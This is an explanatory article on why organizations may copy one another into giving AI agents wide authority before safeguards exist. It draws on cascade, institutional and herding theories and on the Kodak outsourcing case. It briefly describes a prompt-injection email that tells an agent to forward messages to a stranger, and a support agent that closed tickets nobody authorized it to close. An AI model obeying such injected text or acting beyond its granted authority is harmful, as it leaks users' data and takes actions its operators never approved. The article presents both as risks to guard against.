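# Imitation pressure and the premature adoption of autonomous AI agents by organizations

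## AI agents, the authority firms give them, and when adoption is premature

Organizations often adopt a new practice because others have. This influence is called imitation pressure, and it is separate from anything a firm has learned about the practice for itself. Researchers have studied it in outsourcing contracts, business software and management techniques. Since about 2024, the question of whether firms are imitating each other has also come up over AI agents, which do work on a company's systems instead of only answering questions about it. Some firms have given agents wide authority before being able to test, limit, monitor and undo what the agents do. Imitation may explain much of this haste, or firms may be moving quickly because agents are worth having.

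An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot, by contrast, produces text, and the person who reads it decides what to do next. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which may describe what should be done, and agentic AI, which can attempt to do it.

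*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. In the paper's example, an agent handles receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. Without tools, the same model could read the receipts but could not submit the claim. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before it tries again.

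The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an explainer for the French data protection authority, reports that the OECD found around ten competing definitions, and that people use "conversational agent" for everything from a simple chatbot to a system with access to outside applications. Most of the definitions include the ability to act on an environment and change it, which is also what matters for a firm's losses.

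### The parts of an agent's authority

An agent's authority is what it may read, change, spend or send without a person approving it first. This is separate from what the agent is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, so a highly capable agent can work under narrow permissions. Two firms that buy the same product can therefore run different risks, depending on the authority they give it.

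Permission to read data is often harmless on its own but can become dangerous when combined with other permissions. Anthropic describes an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that can read the inbox but not send mail cannot comply. If it has both permissions, a single malicious message can cause it to leak the contents of the mailbox.

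An agent with the power to change things can edit records, files, code and settings, and a firm can grant this power without meaning to. The Canadian guide describes a case in which a customer service agent was only supposed to draft replies. During a surge in requests, it began closing tickets because the ticketing software automatically marked a ticket as resolved after certain reply or routing actions. Nobody had decided to let the agent close tickets, but it could do whatever the connected software allowed.

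An agent that spends money or sends messages can affect customers, suppliers and banks outside the firm. Firms usually control this by setting a threshold above which the agent needs approval. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

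Firms also have to decide who approves which actions. Feng and colleagues rank the user's role in five steps, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) marks the point on a similar scale where the agent stops recommending and starts executing, after which "failures become actions rather than advice". Anthropic notes that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the repeated prompts, and IMDA warns of alert fatigue among people who must watch agents continuously. Frequent approvals can therefore provide less of a check than the permission settings suggest.

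*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, determined by the tool and how hard the action is to roll back in practice, regardless of who authorized it. An email to a customer, for example, cannot be recalled just because a manager approved it. IMDA contrasts rescheduling a meeting, which is easy, with a sale or a contract, which creates obligations to other people.

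Safeguards are the tests, permission limits, approvals, monitoring and recovery plans that contain the harm an agent can do. IMDA's framework describes how one firm, Dayos, which sells business automation, tried to match safeguards to an agent's authority. Before replacing its own IT ticketing system with an agent, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in license fees. This is a company's account of its own product,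 but it shows that a firm can set an agent's authority by task before launch and still save money.

### A refund agent with and without limits

An invented example shows how much the settings matter. An online shop lets an agent settle the 200 refund requests it receives each day. The shop's most expensive item costs $2,000, and the payment system will not refund more than the customer paid.

In the cautious setting, the agent may refund up to $50 by itself and must pass anything larger to a clerk. Every morning the clerk checks all of the previous day's refunds. In the loose setting, the shop sets no limit and assigns no reviewer, so the first person to check the refunds is the accountant who closes the books after 30 days.

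The worst loss before anyone notices is the number of requests per day, times the largest refund the agent can make, times the days until someone looks:

| Limit per refund | Who looks, and when | Worst loss before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Clerk, after 1 day | 200 × $50 × 1 = $10,000 |
| $50 | Accountant, after 30 days | 200 × $50 × 30 = $300,000 |
| None (price of the item, up to $2,000) | Clerk, after 1 day | 200 × $2,000 × 1 = $400,000 |
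| None (price of the item, up to $2,000) | Accountant, after 30 days | 200 × $2,000 × 30 = $12,000,000 |

Dropping the limit multiplies the exposure by 40, dropping the review multiplies it by 30, and dropping both multiplies it by 1,200. The effects of removing such safeguards multiply, so a firm that removes two at once takes on far more risk than it would expect from judging each removal separately.

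The $10,000 figure holds only if the clerk spots the problem at the first check and requests stay at 200 a day. If word spreads that the shop pays anyone who asks, and requests rise to 2,000, the shop can lose $100,000 in a day even with the cautious setting. A cap on total daily payouts, say $5,000, would limit the loss however many people asked.

Losses in an ordinary month are much smaller. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 2% of requests, or four a day, and that the average mistake costs $40 with the limit and $150 without it. Over 30 days, the shop with the limit loses $4,800 and the shop without it loses $18,000. A manager may reasonably wonder whether saving $13,200 justifies the clerk's mornings and the customers' wait. The $12 million exposure does not appear in the monthly accounts until something goes badly wrong.

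### What makes adoption premature

Adoption is premature when a firm gives an agent more authority than its safeguards could support, judged by what the firm could have known at the time. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, count an organization as adopting AI when it commits resources and puts the tools into its work. A firm can do that for every employee while limiting its agents to read-only access. Its adoption is much less premature than that of a ten-person firm that uses far less AI but gives one agent its banking password.

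The Canadian guide provides a usable test. Under it, departments should consider agents only when they have clearly defined the intended outcomes, made the limits on decisions explicit, named who is accountable, and can test, monitor and manage the risks throughout the system's life. The shop that let its agent issue refunds without limits or monitoring fails at least two of these conditions, and it could have known this on launch day. What a firm could have known also depends on when it adopted the agent, since a company that connected one to its payment system in 2024 had less published guidance than one that did so after IMDA's framework came out.

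The date of judgment matters because people are bad at ignoring outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again.

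A year without a serious agent failure is weak evidence that a firm was careful, as a hypothetical example shows. If 100 careless firms each have a 5% chance of such a failure in a year, and 100 careful firms each have a 0.5% chance, then on average 95 of the careless firms and 99.5 of the careful ones will avoid one. Someone who knows only that a firm had no serious failure that year should put the chance that it was careless at 49%, down from 50%. A serious failure is much stronger evidence, though not proof, because about 91% of failures happen at careless firms and the other 9% at careful ones.

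Managers tend to misread years without a major failure. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that managers count events in which chance averted a failure as successes, and feel safer afterward. A refund agent that malfunctions for an hour on a quiet Sunday might pay nine people by mistake. The same hour during a holiday sale might cost a hundred times as much, yet the firm will record a small loss and a system that coped, and may then raise the agent's limit.

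### Three claims about copying, and a rival

Three claims are easy to conflate but need different evidence: that firms copy one another, that copying makes them adopt early, and that copying makes them skip safeguards. Each can be true while the next is false.

That many firms adopted agents in the same year is weak evidence of copying. A better model or a price cut reaches all of them at once, and they would move together even if none knew what the others were doing. To show copying, a researcher has to change what a firm knows about other firms while holding the rest constant, ideally by lot. *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment on 515 high-growth startups, has that design. Some of the firms received information about how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. They found 44% more uses for it than the control group and earned 1.9 times the revenue, with the largest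 gains among the top performers. So firms do respond to what others have done, and the response can pay handsomely. But the startups learned how others used AI, which is more than learning that others used it. The result says little about firms that follow a rival's press release. (The theories of why firms copy differ on exactly this point.)

Showing that copying made a firm adopt an agent early requires knowing when the firm would have acted on its own evidence, and some sign that the example of others led it to act sooner. Internal records could show this. If a pilot was due to report in June and the firm switched the agent on for all customers in March, a week after a competitor did, the timing would suggest copying. An experiment could compare launch dates between firms that had heard about their rivals' adoption and firms that had not. Early adoption is not necessarily premature, because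 a firm may launch sooner with its limits and reviews in place.

The claim about safeguards is the hardest to establish. It requires comparing the tests, limits, approvals, monitoring and recovery plans of firms that gave agents the same authority over similar tasks at about the same time, some following their peers and others their own trials. Missing safeguards alone are not enough evidence, since tight budgets, inexperience and permissive default settings can also cause them. It is also unclear whether copying should weaken safeguards or strengthen them. IMDA publishes case studies like the one on Dayos so that other firms can borrow the controls, and the Canadian guide includes the question of whether the government already has a similar agent that a department could use or emulate. But copying may weaken safeguards because outsiders can see a rival's launch but usually not its permission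 settings, so a firm that copies only what it can see gets the agent without the controls.

Yalcinkaya and Bidwell reviewed 197 articles and sorted the influences on AI adoption, such as trust, job fears and training, into those concerning individuals, workflows and the organization itself. Pressure from other firms is not among their key findings, and they assume from the start that organizations are willing to use AI.

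The main rival explanation is that firms are adopting agents quickly because agents already benefit them. There is good evidence for this. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. However, human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the employer got these benefits without giving the agent authority beyond the interview.

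The gains are harder to find across whole companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of firms saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years, though firms expected a 1.4% rise in productivity over the next three. The survey covers all kinds of AI, and much of the three-year period came before today's agents existed, so it cannot show that agents fail to raise productivity. It does suggest that many firms were acting on expected gains, and such expectations can come from a firm's own trials or from what others seem to believe.

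If agents are profitable, every week of testing costs money, so even a firm that ignored its rivals would have a reason to launch early and cut corners. But it should cut different corners from a firm that imitates its peers. It should give agents authority where it has measured a gain, and keep inexpensive safeguards such as a $50 limit, which cuts the worst case by a factor of 40. The imitator would give agents authority wherever its peers had, regardless of its own trial results.

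## Why firms copy one another

A firm may have several motives for following its peers in giving an AI agent wide authority. It may treat their choice as evidence that agents work, or it may want to look as modern and well run as they do. Its managers may worry about their careers if they go their own way and turn out to be wrong. It may also expect to lose customers if agents work and only its rivals have them. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001), a review of research on investors and firms, draws similar distinctions between learning from others, concern for reputation, and the effects of people's choices on each other's payoffs. The motives often occur together, but they lead to different predictions about which firms adopt agents, how soon, and how carefully.

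### Learning from other firms' choices

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible decision makers who choose one after another can all make the same mistake. When the model is applied to firms, each firm decides in turn whether to adopt a practice that is, at the start, equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each firm has some private evidence, such as the result of a pilot, and can see what earlier firms decided but not the evidence they had. An informational cascade begins when a firm's best choice no longer depends on its own evidence.

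Suppose a practice is profitable and a pilot gives the right result 70% of the time. The first firm acts on its pilot's result. The second firm can infer that result from the first firm's decision. If its own pilot gives the same result, it makes the same choice. If the results differ, they cancel out and the second firm tosses a coin.

| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
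| Both adopt (correct cascade) | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 59.5% |
| Both reject (wrong cascade) | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 19.5% |
| One adopts, one rejects (no cascade) | 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ | 21% |

A third firm that has seen two adoptions knows that the first pilot was favorable and that the second probably was. Even if its own pilot was unfavorable, the chance that the practice pays is 57%, so it adopts. Since it would have adopted whatever the result of its pilot, the fourth firm learns nothing from its decision and faces the same choice with the same information. Every later firm adopts too. Two rejections start a run of rejections in the same way. If the first two firms make different choices, their evidence cancels out and the third firm is in the same position as the first.

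The chance that no cascade has started falls from 21% after two firms to 4.4% after four and 0.04% after ten. Almost every sequence therefore ends in a cascade, and about 25% of cascades are wrong (19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5)). This means that when a practice is unprofitable, firm after firm still adopts it about a quarter of the time.

A firm in a cascade is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a firm that relies only on its own pilot. But copying also makes firms more likely to be wrong together. If 1,000 firms each follow their own pilots, about 300 get it wrong. If they decide in sequence and watch each other, there is a 25% chance that nearly all of them get it wrong. Copying also wastes most of the information from their pilots. Nine firms that pooled their pilot results and went with the majority would be right 90% of the time, and a few hundred would almost never be wrong.

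*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, describes the problem as an externality because a firm that copies makes a good decision for itself but leaves later firms no better informed. It also cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices over their own information. Such behavior therefore occurs outside the model too, though a trader's decision takes much less time and organization than a company's.

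A small drop in the first firm's expertise can leave most of the firms that follow it better off. If the first firm's pilot is right 71% of the time and every other firm's is right 70% of the time, the second firm always copies the first, and so does every later firm, so all of them are right only 71% of the time. If the first firm's pilot is right 69% of the time, the second firm follows its own evidence, and the third firm, which can learn from both, is right 78% of the time.

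According to the model, copying should be most common among firms with weak evidence of their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the best-informed firms to act first, because all firms would like to wait and watch others, but the best-informed have the least to gain from waiting. Firms are likely to hesitate at first, then rush to follow.

In the model, firms that have to pay for information buy it only until a cascade starts, because a pilot that cannot change the decision is not worth its cost. But a pilot of an AI agent has a second use that the model doesn't include. It can show which refunds the agent gets wrong, and therefore what limit to set on its authority. A firm that cancels the pilot because "everyone has already decided" loses this information too.

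Managers may also overestimate the evidence that many adopters provide. In the model, firms understand that most adopters were copying, so they put the chance that the practice is worthwhile at 75% whether they see two adopters or two thousand. A manager who took ten adopters for ten independent favorable pilots would put it at 99.98% and have little reason to pay for a recovery plan.

### Why a little news can end a cascade

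Because later adopters add no evidence, a cascade is as easy to break after a thousand adoptions as after two. Suppose an unfavorable public report appears that is as reliable as one firm's pilot. It lowers the chance that the practice pays from 75% to 57%. A firm whose own pilot was also unfavorable now puts the chance at 36% and rejects the practice. Firms are following their own pilots again, so others can learn from their decisions. Any unfavorable report that is right more than about 57% of the time would break the cascade in this way.

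If the practice does not pay, later firms have a 62% chance of settling on rejecting it, and otherwise the adoption cascade resumes. If the practice does pay and the report was mistaken, they have only an 11% chance of abandoning it. A single report therefore corrects bad cascades much more often than it ruins good ones.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The growers had good information about yields, which are easy to measure and to see from the road, but they learned about the taste only after many of them had switched.

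Even a suspicion that conditions have changed can end a cascade. In another of the paper's examples, the right choice has a 5% chance of changing partway through the sequence, but behavior has a more than 9% chance of changing. People in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence, so they are ready to switch when they think it may be out of date. Each new AI model gives firms a reason to think that about their choices on agents.

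If public information keeps arriving, a group usually settles on the correct choice. When private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, Bikhchandani and colleagues estimate an 81% chance that the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth decision. An average of one public release per thousand decisions raises that chance to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. This works only if the releases are a fair sample of the evidence, and companies announce their launches more readily than their failures.

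Suppose ten firms adopt a practice that is unprofitable. Seven find that it fails, and three, by luck, think that it works. If all ten publish their results, an observer who began with even odds will put the chance that the practice is profitable at 3%. If only the three satisfied firms publish, an observer who takes their reports at face value will put it at 93%. An observer who knows that ten firms adopted the practice, and that firms stay quiet about failures, can work out what the seven silent ones probably found. But silent firms are hard to count when some are still running their trials and others never announced that they had started.

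When firms hide their failures, a cascade of mistaken adoption can continue long after most adopters have privately learned that it was a mistake. Hiding failures also makes the eventual correction more abrupt, since one public report may prompt other firms to disclose similar results.

### Looking like a well-run organization

The cascade model assumes that firms want the practice that works. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) instead try to explain why organizations keep adding departments, policies and procedures, even though researchers have repeatedly found large gaps between these formal structures and the work people do. They argue that such structures bring legitimacy, the judgment of investors, customers, regulators and peers that an organization is run as it should be. Legitimacy makes it easier to get loans, donations and contracts, so a practice can help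 an organization survive without improving its work.

"Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that using an accepted technical method makes an organization look modern and "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". Econometric analyses, for example, can reassure investors about a plan even if nobody reads, understands or believes them. If the plan then fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

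In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in the same field grow so alike. They identified three processes, which Endacott and Leonardi summarize in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*. Coercive isomorphism comes from political pressure and cultural expectations, and normative isomorphism comes from the shared standards of a profession. In mimetic isomorphism, organizations that are unsure what to do copy others. DiMaggio and Powell tie isomorphic change to unclear goals and poorly understood technology, among other conditions. A board that tells its managers to "do something with agents" creates both of these conditions.

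Firms can also become alike without copying one another. Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI tools can make organizations more similar because the tools learn from many users' data and select what suits the average user. One of their examples is Google's predictive text, which gives the same phrases to people who would have written different emails. By the same reasoning, two firms that have never heard of each other could give their agents identical permissions because they bought the same product and kept its default settings.

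Legitimacy should matter most where outsiders cannot easily judge results. Meyer and Rowan place schools, research units and government bureaucracies at this end of the scale, and producers whose customers can inspect what they buy at the other. They also argue that an organization loses legitimacy when it innovates in important ways, which suggests that firms seeking approval will wait until a practice is respectable. After that, the pressure grows with each adopter, because the remaining firms look increasingly out of date. In a cascade, later adopters add nothing to the pressure, and this difference helps tell the two apart. Firms that reconsider after one bad report were probably learning from each other, while those that carry on despite a series of bad reports are more likely to be motivated by approval or rivalry.

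The theory's most important prediction about care is decoupling, which means adopting a practice in name while leaving daily work, or the controls the practice needs, unchanged. In Meyer and Rowan's account, an organization adopts a structure because outsiders expect it, but the structure does not suit the work, so following it closely would be inefficient. Close inspection would document the mismatch and endanger the approval that the structure was meant to win. The organization therefore keeps the structure, lets people work as they see fit, and avoids measuring the results. Hospitals, they write, try to ignore information on cure rates. They add that decoupling need not be fraud, since people who believe in the organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things run.

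With AI agents, decoupling can make a firm either safer or less safe than it appears. A firm may announce an agent while its staff go on doing the work, so the agent has little authority and can do little harm. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the example of a service advertised as fully autonomous that relies on people. Another firm may give an agent real authority, enough to empty an account, without putting the safeguards it claims into practice. Elsayed also lists an example of missing safeguards, an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

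Meyer and Rowan propose tests of their theory, such as whether banks lend more to otherwise identical firms whose plans include econometric projections, but they do not measure how often decoupling happens. The theory also has a more hopeful implication than they draw from it. If insurers and regulators come to regard permission limits and monitoring as signs of a well-run firm, firms seeking approval will adopt those too, though possibly only on paper. To find out whether a firm actually uses these controls, an outsider has to ask for evidence, such as a record of blocked actions.

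### Managers who fear being wrong alone

The person who decides whether a firm adopts an agent usually has their own career to consider. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes how managers sometimes mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Economists call this reputational herding. It is inefficient for society but can be rational for the managers, who want a reputation for ability in the labor market.

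*Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), identifies the key assumption behind this reasoning, which is that able managers tend to see the same evidence while less able managers see unrelated noise. Since even good evidence is sometimes misleading, able managers will sometimes all make the same mistake. A manager who makes the same mistake as others may therefore be an able one.

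An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. A company's directors think that each of two managers has a 50% chance of being able. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. The directors assume that each manager acts on his or her own evidence. After the results are in, they rate the second manager's chance of being able as follows:

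| Second manager's choice | First manager chose the same | First manager chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 47% |
| Wrong | 53% | 20% |

If both managers are wrong, the second manager's standing rises slightly, from 50% to 53%, but if only the second is wrong, it falls to 20%. Being right alone also lowers it somewhat, because two able managers would never have disagreed, so the disagreement counts against both. A second manager whose pilot went badly therefore does best to ignore the result and copy the first. If the directors realize that the second manager always copies, they learn nothing from the agreement and the manager's standing stays at 50%, which is still better than either result of dissent in the table.

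The example uses an extreme version of the assumption that able managers' evidence is correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen's (2000) comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* shows that the model produces herding without this correlation, except in degenerate cases. A manager who wants to be seen to be right will follow a colleague whenever the colleague's choice is stronger evidence than the manager's own. Reputational herding is more plausible because it requires less, but it is also harder to distinguish from ordinary learning, since managers protecting their reputations and managers learning from others may copy in the same circumstances.

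Comparing managers with owners is one way to tell whether firms copy because of the evidence or because copying helps managers' careers. An owner who runs the firm has no employer to impress, and so should copy only when the evidence favors it. If hired managers copy in situations where owners with the same information do not, career concerns are a likely reason. Another sign of career concerns would be an unfavorable pilot report that never reached the board.

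Few managers who fear making a mistake alone want to be the first or last to adopt agents, so they will probably adopt at about the same time, once some respected firms have done so. They will probably also be about as careful as others in their industry. If no competitor reviews refunds daily, a manager who asks for such a review delays the launch and gets no credit for any disaster it prevents. But if monitoring is standard in the industry, the same manager will insist on it, because a manager whose agent fails without the usual controls has made a mistake alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a related model by Zwiebel, in which managers stick to inferior industry standards because firms judge them against one another.

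### Fear of losing ground

A rival's adoption can change what a firm stands to gain or lose without changing what it believes. Suppose adopting agents costs a firm $2 million, and the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that they will work well in its market. If they work and it is the only one to adopt them, it gains $5 million. The expected gain is $1.5 million, which is less than the cost, so the firm waits.

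Suppose the firm's main rival then adopts agents. If the firm has none and agents work, it will lose $8 million of business. It puts the chance that they work at 30%, so its expected loss is $2.4 million. If both firms have agents, neither gains on the other, and the firm loses only the $2 million it spends on them. It therefore adopts agents, even though it still thinks they will probably fail.

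The firm changes its decision because it has more to lose by falling behind ($8 million) than to gain by getting ahead ($5 million). If both figures were $5 million, the rival's adoption would make no difference. Rivalry can also discourage copying, since the first firm to adopt may have already won the customers who care. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the effects firms have on each other's payoffs can lead them to make different choices as well as similar ones. Whether competitors' adoption is a good reason to adopt therefore depends on how easily customers in that market switch and whether they come back.

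Some evidence suggests that firms feel this pressure. Endacott and Leonardi cite a 2021 study by Iwuanyanwu that found organizations were more likely to invest in AI when they felt pressed to satisfy customers and become more competitive. But a manager who reports competitive pressure may be describing a real threat to sales, a worry about looking outdated, or both.

A firm that copies because of rivalry should act soon after a close competitor does and pay little attention to firms in other industries. Rivalry leaves the firm short of time, which can explain why it shortened its trial. It does not explain why the firm skipped a quick safeguard such as a refund limit, unless the limit would have slowed the service that customers were comparing.

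### Fads, fashions and mindful adoption

Eric Abrahamson's *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991) fits these motives into a broader scheme. Researchers had usually assumed that innovations spread because they benefit adopters. Abrahamson objected that this assumption cannot explain why useless practices spread or useful ones disappear. He asked of any wave of adoption whether organizations were copying others, and whether the influence came from inside or outside the group of adopters.

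| | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Influence from inside the group | Efficient choice | Fad |
| Influence from outside the group | Forced selection | Fashion |

Under efficient choice, each firm compares the options and picks what suits its goals. Under forced selection, a powerful outside body, such as a government, imposes a practice. In a fashion, firms follow outside trendsetters such as consultants, business schools and the press, while in a fad they follow each other.

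The scheme helps identify where to look for evidence. If agents spread as a fashion, firms that use the same consultants should adopt them at similar times, even if the firms do not compete. If agents spread as a fad, adoption should pass between firms that watch each other. Evidence of forced selection would appear in contracts and regulations. But the scheme places each wave of adoption in a single category, and a wave can move between categories. A practice may begin as an efficient choice by a few firms with unusual needs, become a fashion once consultants write about those firms, and end as a condition in a large customer's contracts.

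Efficient choice also does not guarantee care. A firm with excellent evidence that an agent saves money may still leave it unsupervised, while a firm caught up in a fad may set strict limits. *Innovating Mindfully with Information Technology* (2004), by Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller, addresses this problem by distinguishing mindful firms, which base their reasoning about a technology on their own circumstances, from mindless firms, which do not. The distinction applies from a firm's first efforts to understand the technology, through adoption and implementation, until the technology becomes part of ordinary operations.

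A mindful firm may still adopt agents because it thinks its competitors are probably right about them, but it works out for itself which tasks to hand over, as Dayos did when it scored each type of IT ticket before launch. A mindless firm copies the launch date and the list of tasks along with the decision to adopt, without asking whether the firm it is copying had better records, more engineers or an easier way to reverse mistakes.

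Mindfulness takes time and attention that a firm cannot give to every purchase. A firm can reasonably buy the same spreadsheet software as everyone else without studying the decision. The case for mindfulness is much stronger when a mistake would be expensive and the right choice depends on facts that differ between firms, as with an agent that has authority over payments.

### Copying what is common and copying what pays

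Firms can also choose whom to copy. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026) simulated 1,000 firms over 100 periods, with each firm able to watch about four others. One percent of firms started with a new digital technology. Each of the rest adopted it once the share of adopters among the firms it watched reached a threshold, which averaged 70%. One version of the rule counted all the firms it watched, and the other counted only those doing better than itself.

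The technology hardly spread when firms copied what was common, with a median final share of 1.2%, but the median was 90% when they copied firms that were doing better. Under that second rule, adoption took off rapidly in 99% of runs. When only one firm in a hundred has adopted, almost no firm finds that 70% of those around it have done so. But an adopter soon outperforms its neighbors, and a neighbor may find that the only firm ahead of it is an adopter. The share of adopters among the firms ahead of it is then 100%.

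Almirall and colleagues also tested how much this result depends on their modeling choices. Adoption never took off when firms watched only four others and needed to see at least two successful adopters. It could take off under that stricter rule when firms watched 50 others, provided there were enough early adopters in the right places. Under the original rule with 50 neighbors, a typical firm had seen about 25 successful adopters by the time it switched.

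Firms that copy success in the simulation end up with the better technology, but the model set that technology's average returns at ten times those of the alternative. When the advantage was only twofold, adoption took off in 8% of runs. The simulation does not establish that imitation is harmless, because it includes no bad practice for firms to copy. It also does not show that real firms never follow the crowd, since a 70% requirement and a 1% start leave the crowd rule almost no chance. Almirall and colleagues describe the model as an explanation of a mechanism and did not fit it to data on actual firms.

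Copying successful firms can also spread a practice that loses money on average. Suppose that ten of 100 equally valuable firms adopt a risky practice. Five of them grow in value by 50% and the other five shrink by 60%, for an average loss of 5%. The 90 cautious firms stay the same. If a cautious firm then copies the firms ahead of it, it will adopt the practice too, because all of those firms did. It will overlook the five that shrank because they are now behind it.

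The same can happen with safeguards, since a shop that skips the daily review of refunds may look more profitable until something goes badly wrong. Firms that copy the most profitable users of agents may therefore be copying those that skipped the review and have been lucky so far.

### Is imitation rational?

Many economists would not consider imitation a failing. Bikhchandani and colleagues call it "entirely rational" to take account of what others have decided, and in the worked example doing so raises a firm's chance of being right from 70% to 75%. It also saves the cost of a pilot. A small firm that tested everything itself would spend more than it gained and often reach a worse decision.

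This objection is right about the decision to adopt, and it means that copying alone doesn't show carelessness. But copying doesn't benefit everyone it affects. In a cascade, it benefits the firm that copies but harms later firms, which could have learned from that firm's pilot. In reputational herding, it benefits the manager but may also harm the firm. When a firm copies because of rivalry, it may be making the best choice available to it, while both firms end up paying for something that neither would have bought alone.

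Other firms' choices are informative when every firm faces the same question, such as whether a model can read an invoice. They are less informative about what a firm should let an agent do with the invoice, since that depends on the firm's own payment system, its staff and how quickly it would notice an error. Bikhchandani and colleagues show a similar problem in a version of their model where adoption is worth more to some people than to others. If people cannot tell how they differ from those who chose before them, a cascade can lead some to adopt a practice that is wrong for them.

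A firm that copies others rationally should also recognize how uncertain its decision is. In the example, a firm that adopts despite an unfavorable pilot has a 43% chance of being wrong. Adopting is still the better choice, but the firm has good reason to begin with narrow permissions and a tested way to switch the agent off, because it will quite often need to. If firms copied for the reasons in the cascade model, and understood those reasons, the firms with the weakest evidence of their own would set the tightest limits.

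## IT outsourcing after Kodak's 1989 contract

In July 1989 the photography company Eastman Kodak handed four data centers and 300 of its staff to IBM, in a deal worth an estimated $500 million. Other American firms had already begun paying outside suppliers to run their computers, a practice called IT outsourcing. But Kodak was one of the best-known companies in the country, and many more contracts followed. Researchers disagree about whether Kodak's deal caused them. Those who think it did call this the "Kodak effect", and their main evidence is how the number of adopters grew. The same kind of count is the easiest evidence to collect about AI agents, so it matters how strongly such counts support a claim of imitation.

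Lacity and Hirschheim (1993), in *The Information Systems Outsourcing Bandwagon*, describe a quick change in the advice given to executives. In the 1980s executives read that information systems could win customers and keep out rivals. By the early 1990s many consultants and academics were telling them to hand those systems to a supplier, as they did with the cafeteria and the mail, and promising savings of 10% to 50%. Henry Pfendt, Kodak's director of information technology, reduced the decision to one question: "Do you want to manage commodities?" The research firm Yankee Group estimated that every Fortune 500 company would consider outsourcing and that 20% of them would sign a contract by 1994.

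Kodak's apparent success prompted much of this interest. To check the success stories in the press, Lacity and Hirschheim studied 14 Fortune 500 companies that had faced the outsourcing decision, and their findings were less encouraging. A firm can announce its expected savings on the day it signs but may need years to find out whether it achieved them, so executives who read about outsourcing in 1990 were reading mostly about expected savings.

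### Three equations for how a practice spreads

*Diffusion of Information Technology Outsourcing* (Loh and Venkatraman, 1992) tested for the Kodak effect using 60 US contracts from April 1988 to August 1990, found by searching electronic databases of publications. It compared three equations for the growth in the number of adopters, where N is the number of firms that have already adopted, m is the total number that will eventually adopt, and dN/dt is the number of new adoptions per period.

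Under external influence, a source outside the group, such as the press or a supplier's advertising, persuades a fixed share p of the remaining firms in each period. Under internal influence, which Loh and Venkatraman treat as imitation, each adopter persuades a share q of the remaining firms, so the pressure grows with the number of adopters. The mixed equation adds the two influences. The table shows new adoptions for invented values of m = 150, p = 0.03 and q = 0.001.

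| Influence | Equation for dN/dt | At 10 adopters | At 75 adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | p(m − N) | 0.03 × 140 = 4.2 | 0.03 × 75 = 2.3 |
| Internal | qN(m − N) | 0.001 × 10 × 140 = 1.4 | 0.001 × 75 × 75 = 5.6 |
| Mixed | (p + qN)(m − N) | 0.04 × 140 = 5.6 | 0.105 × 75 = 7.9 |

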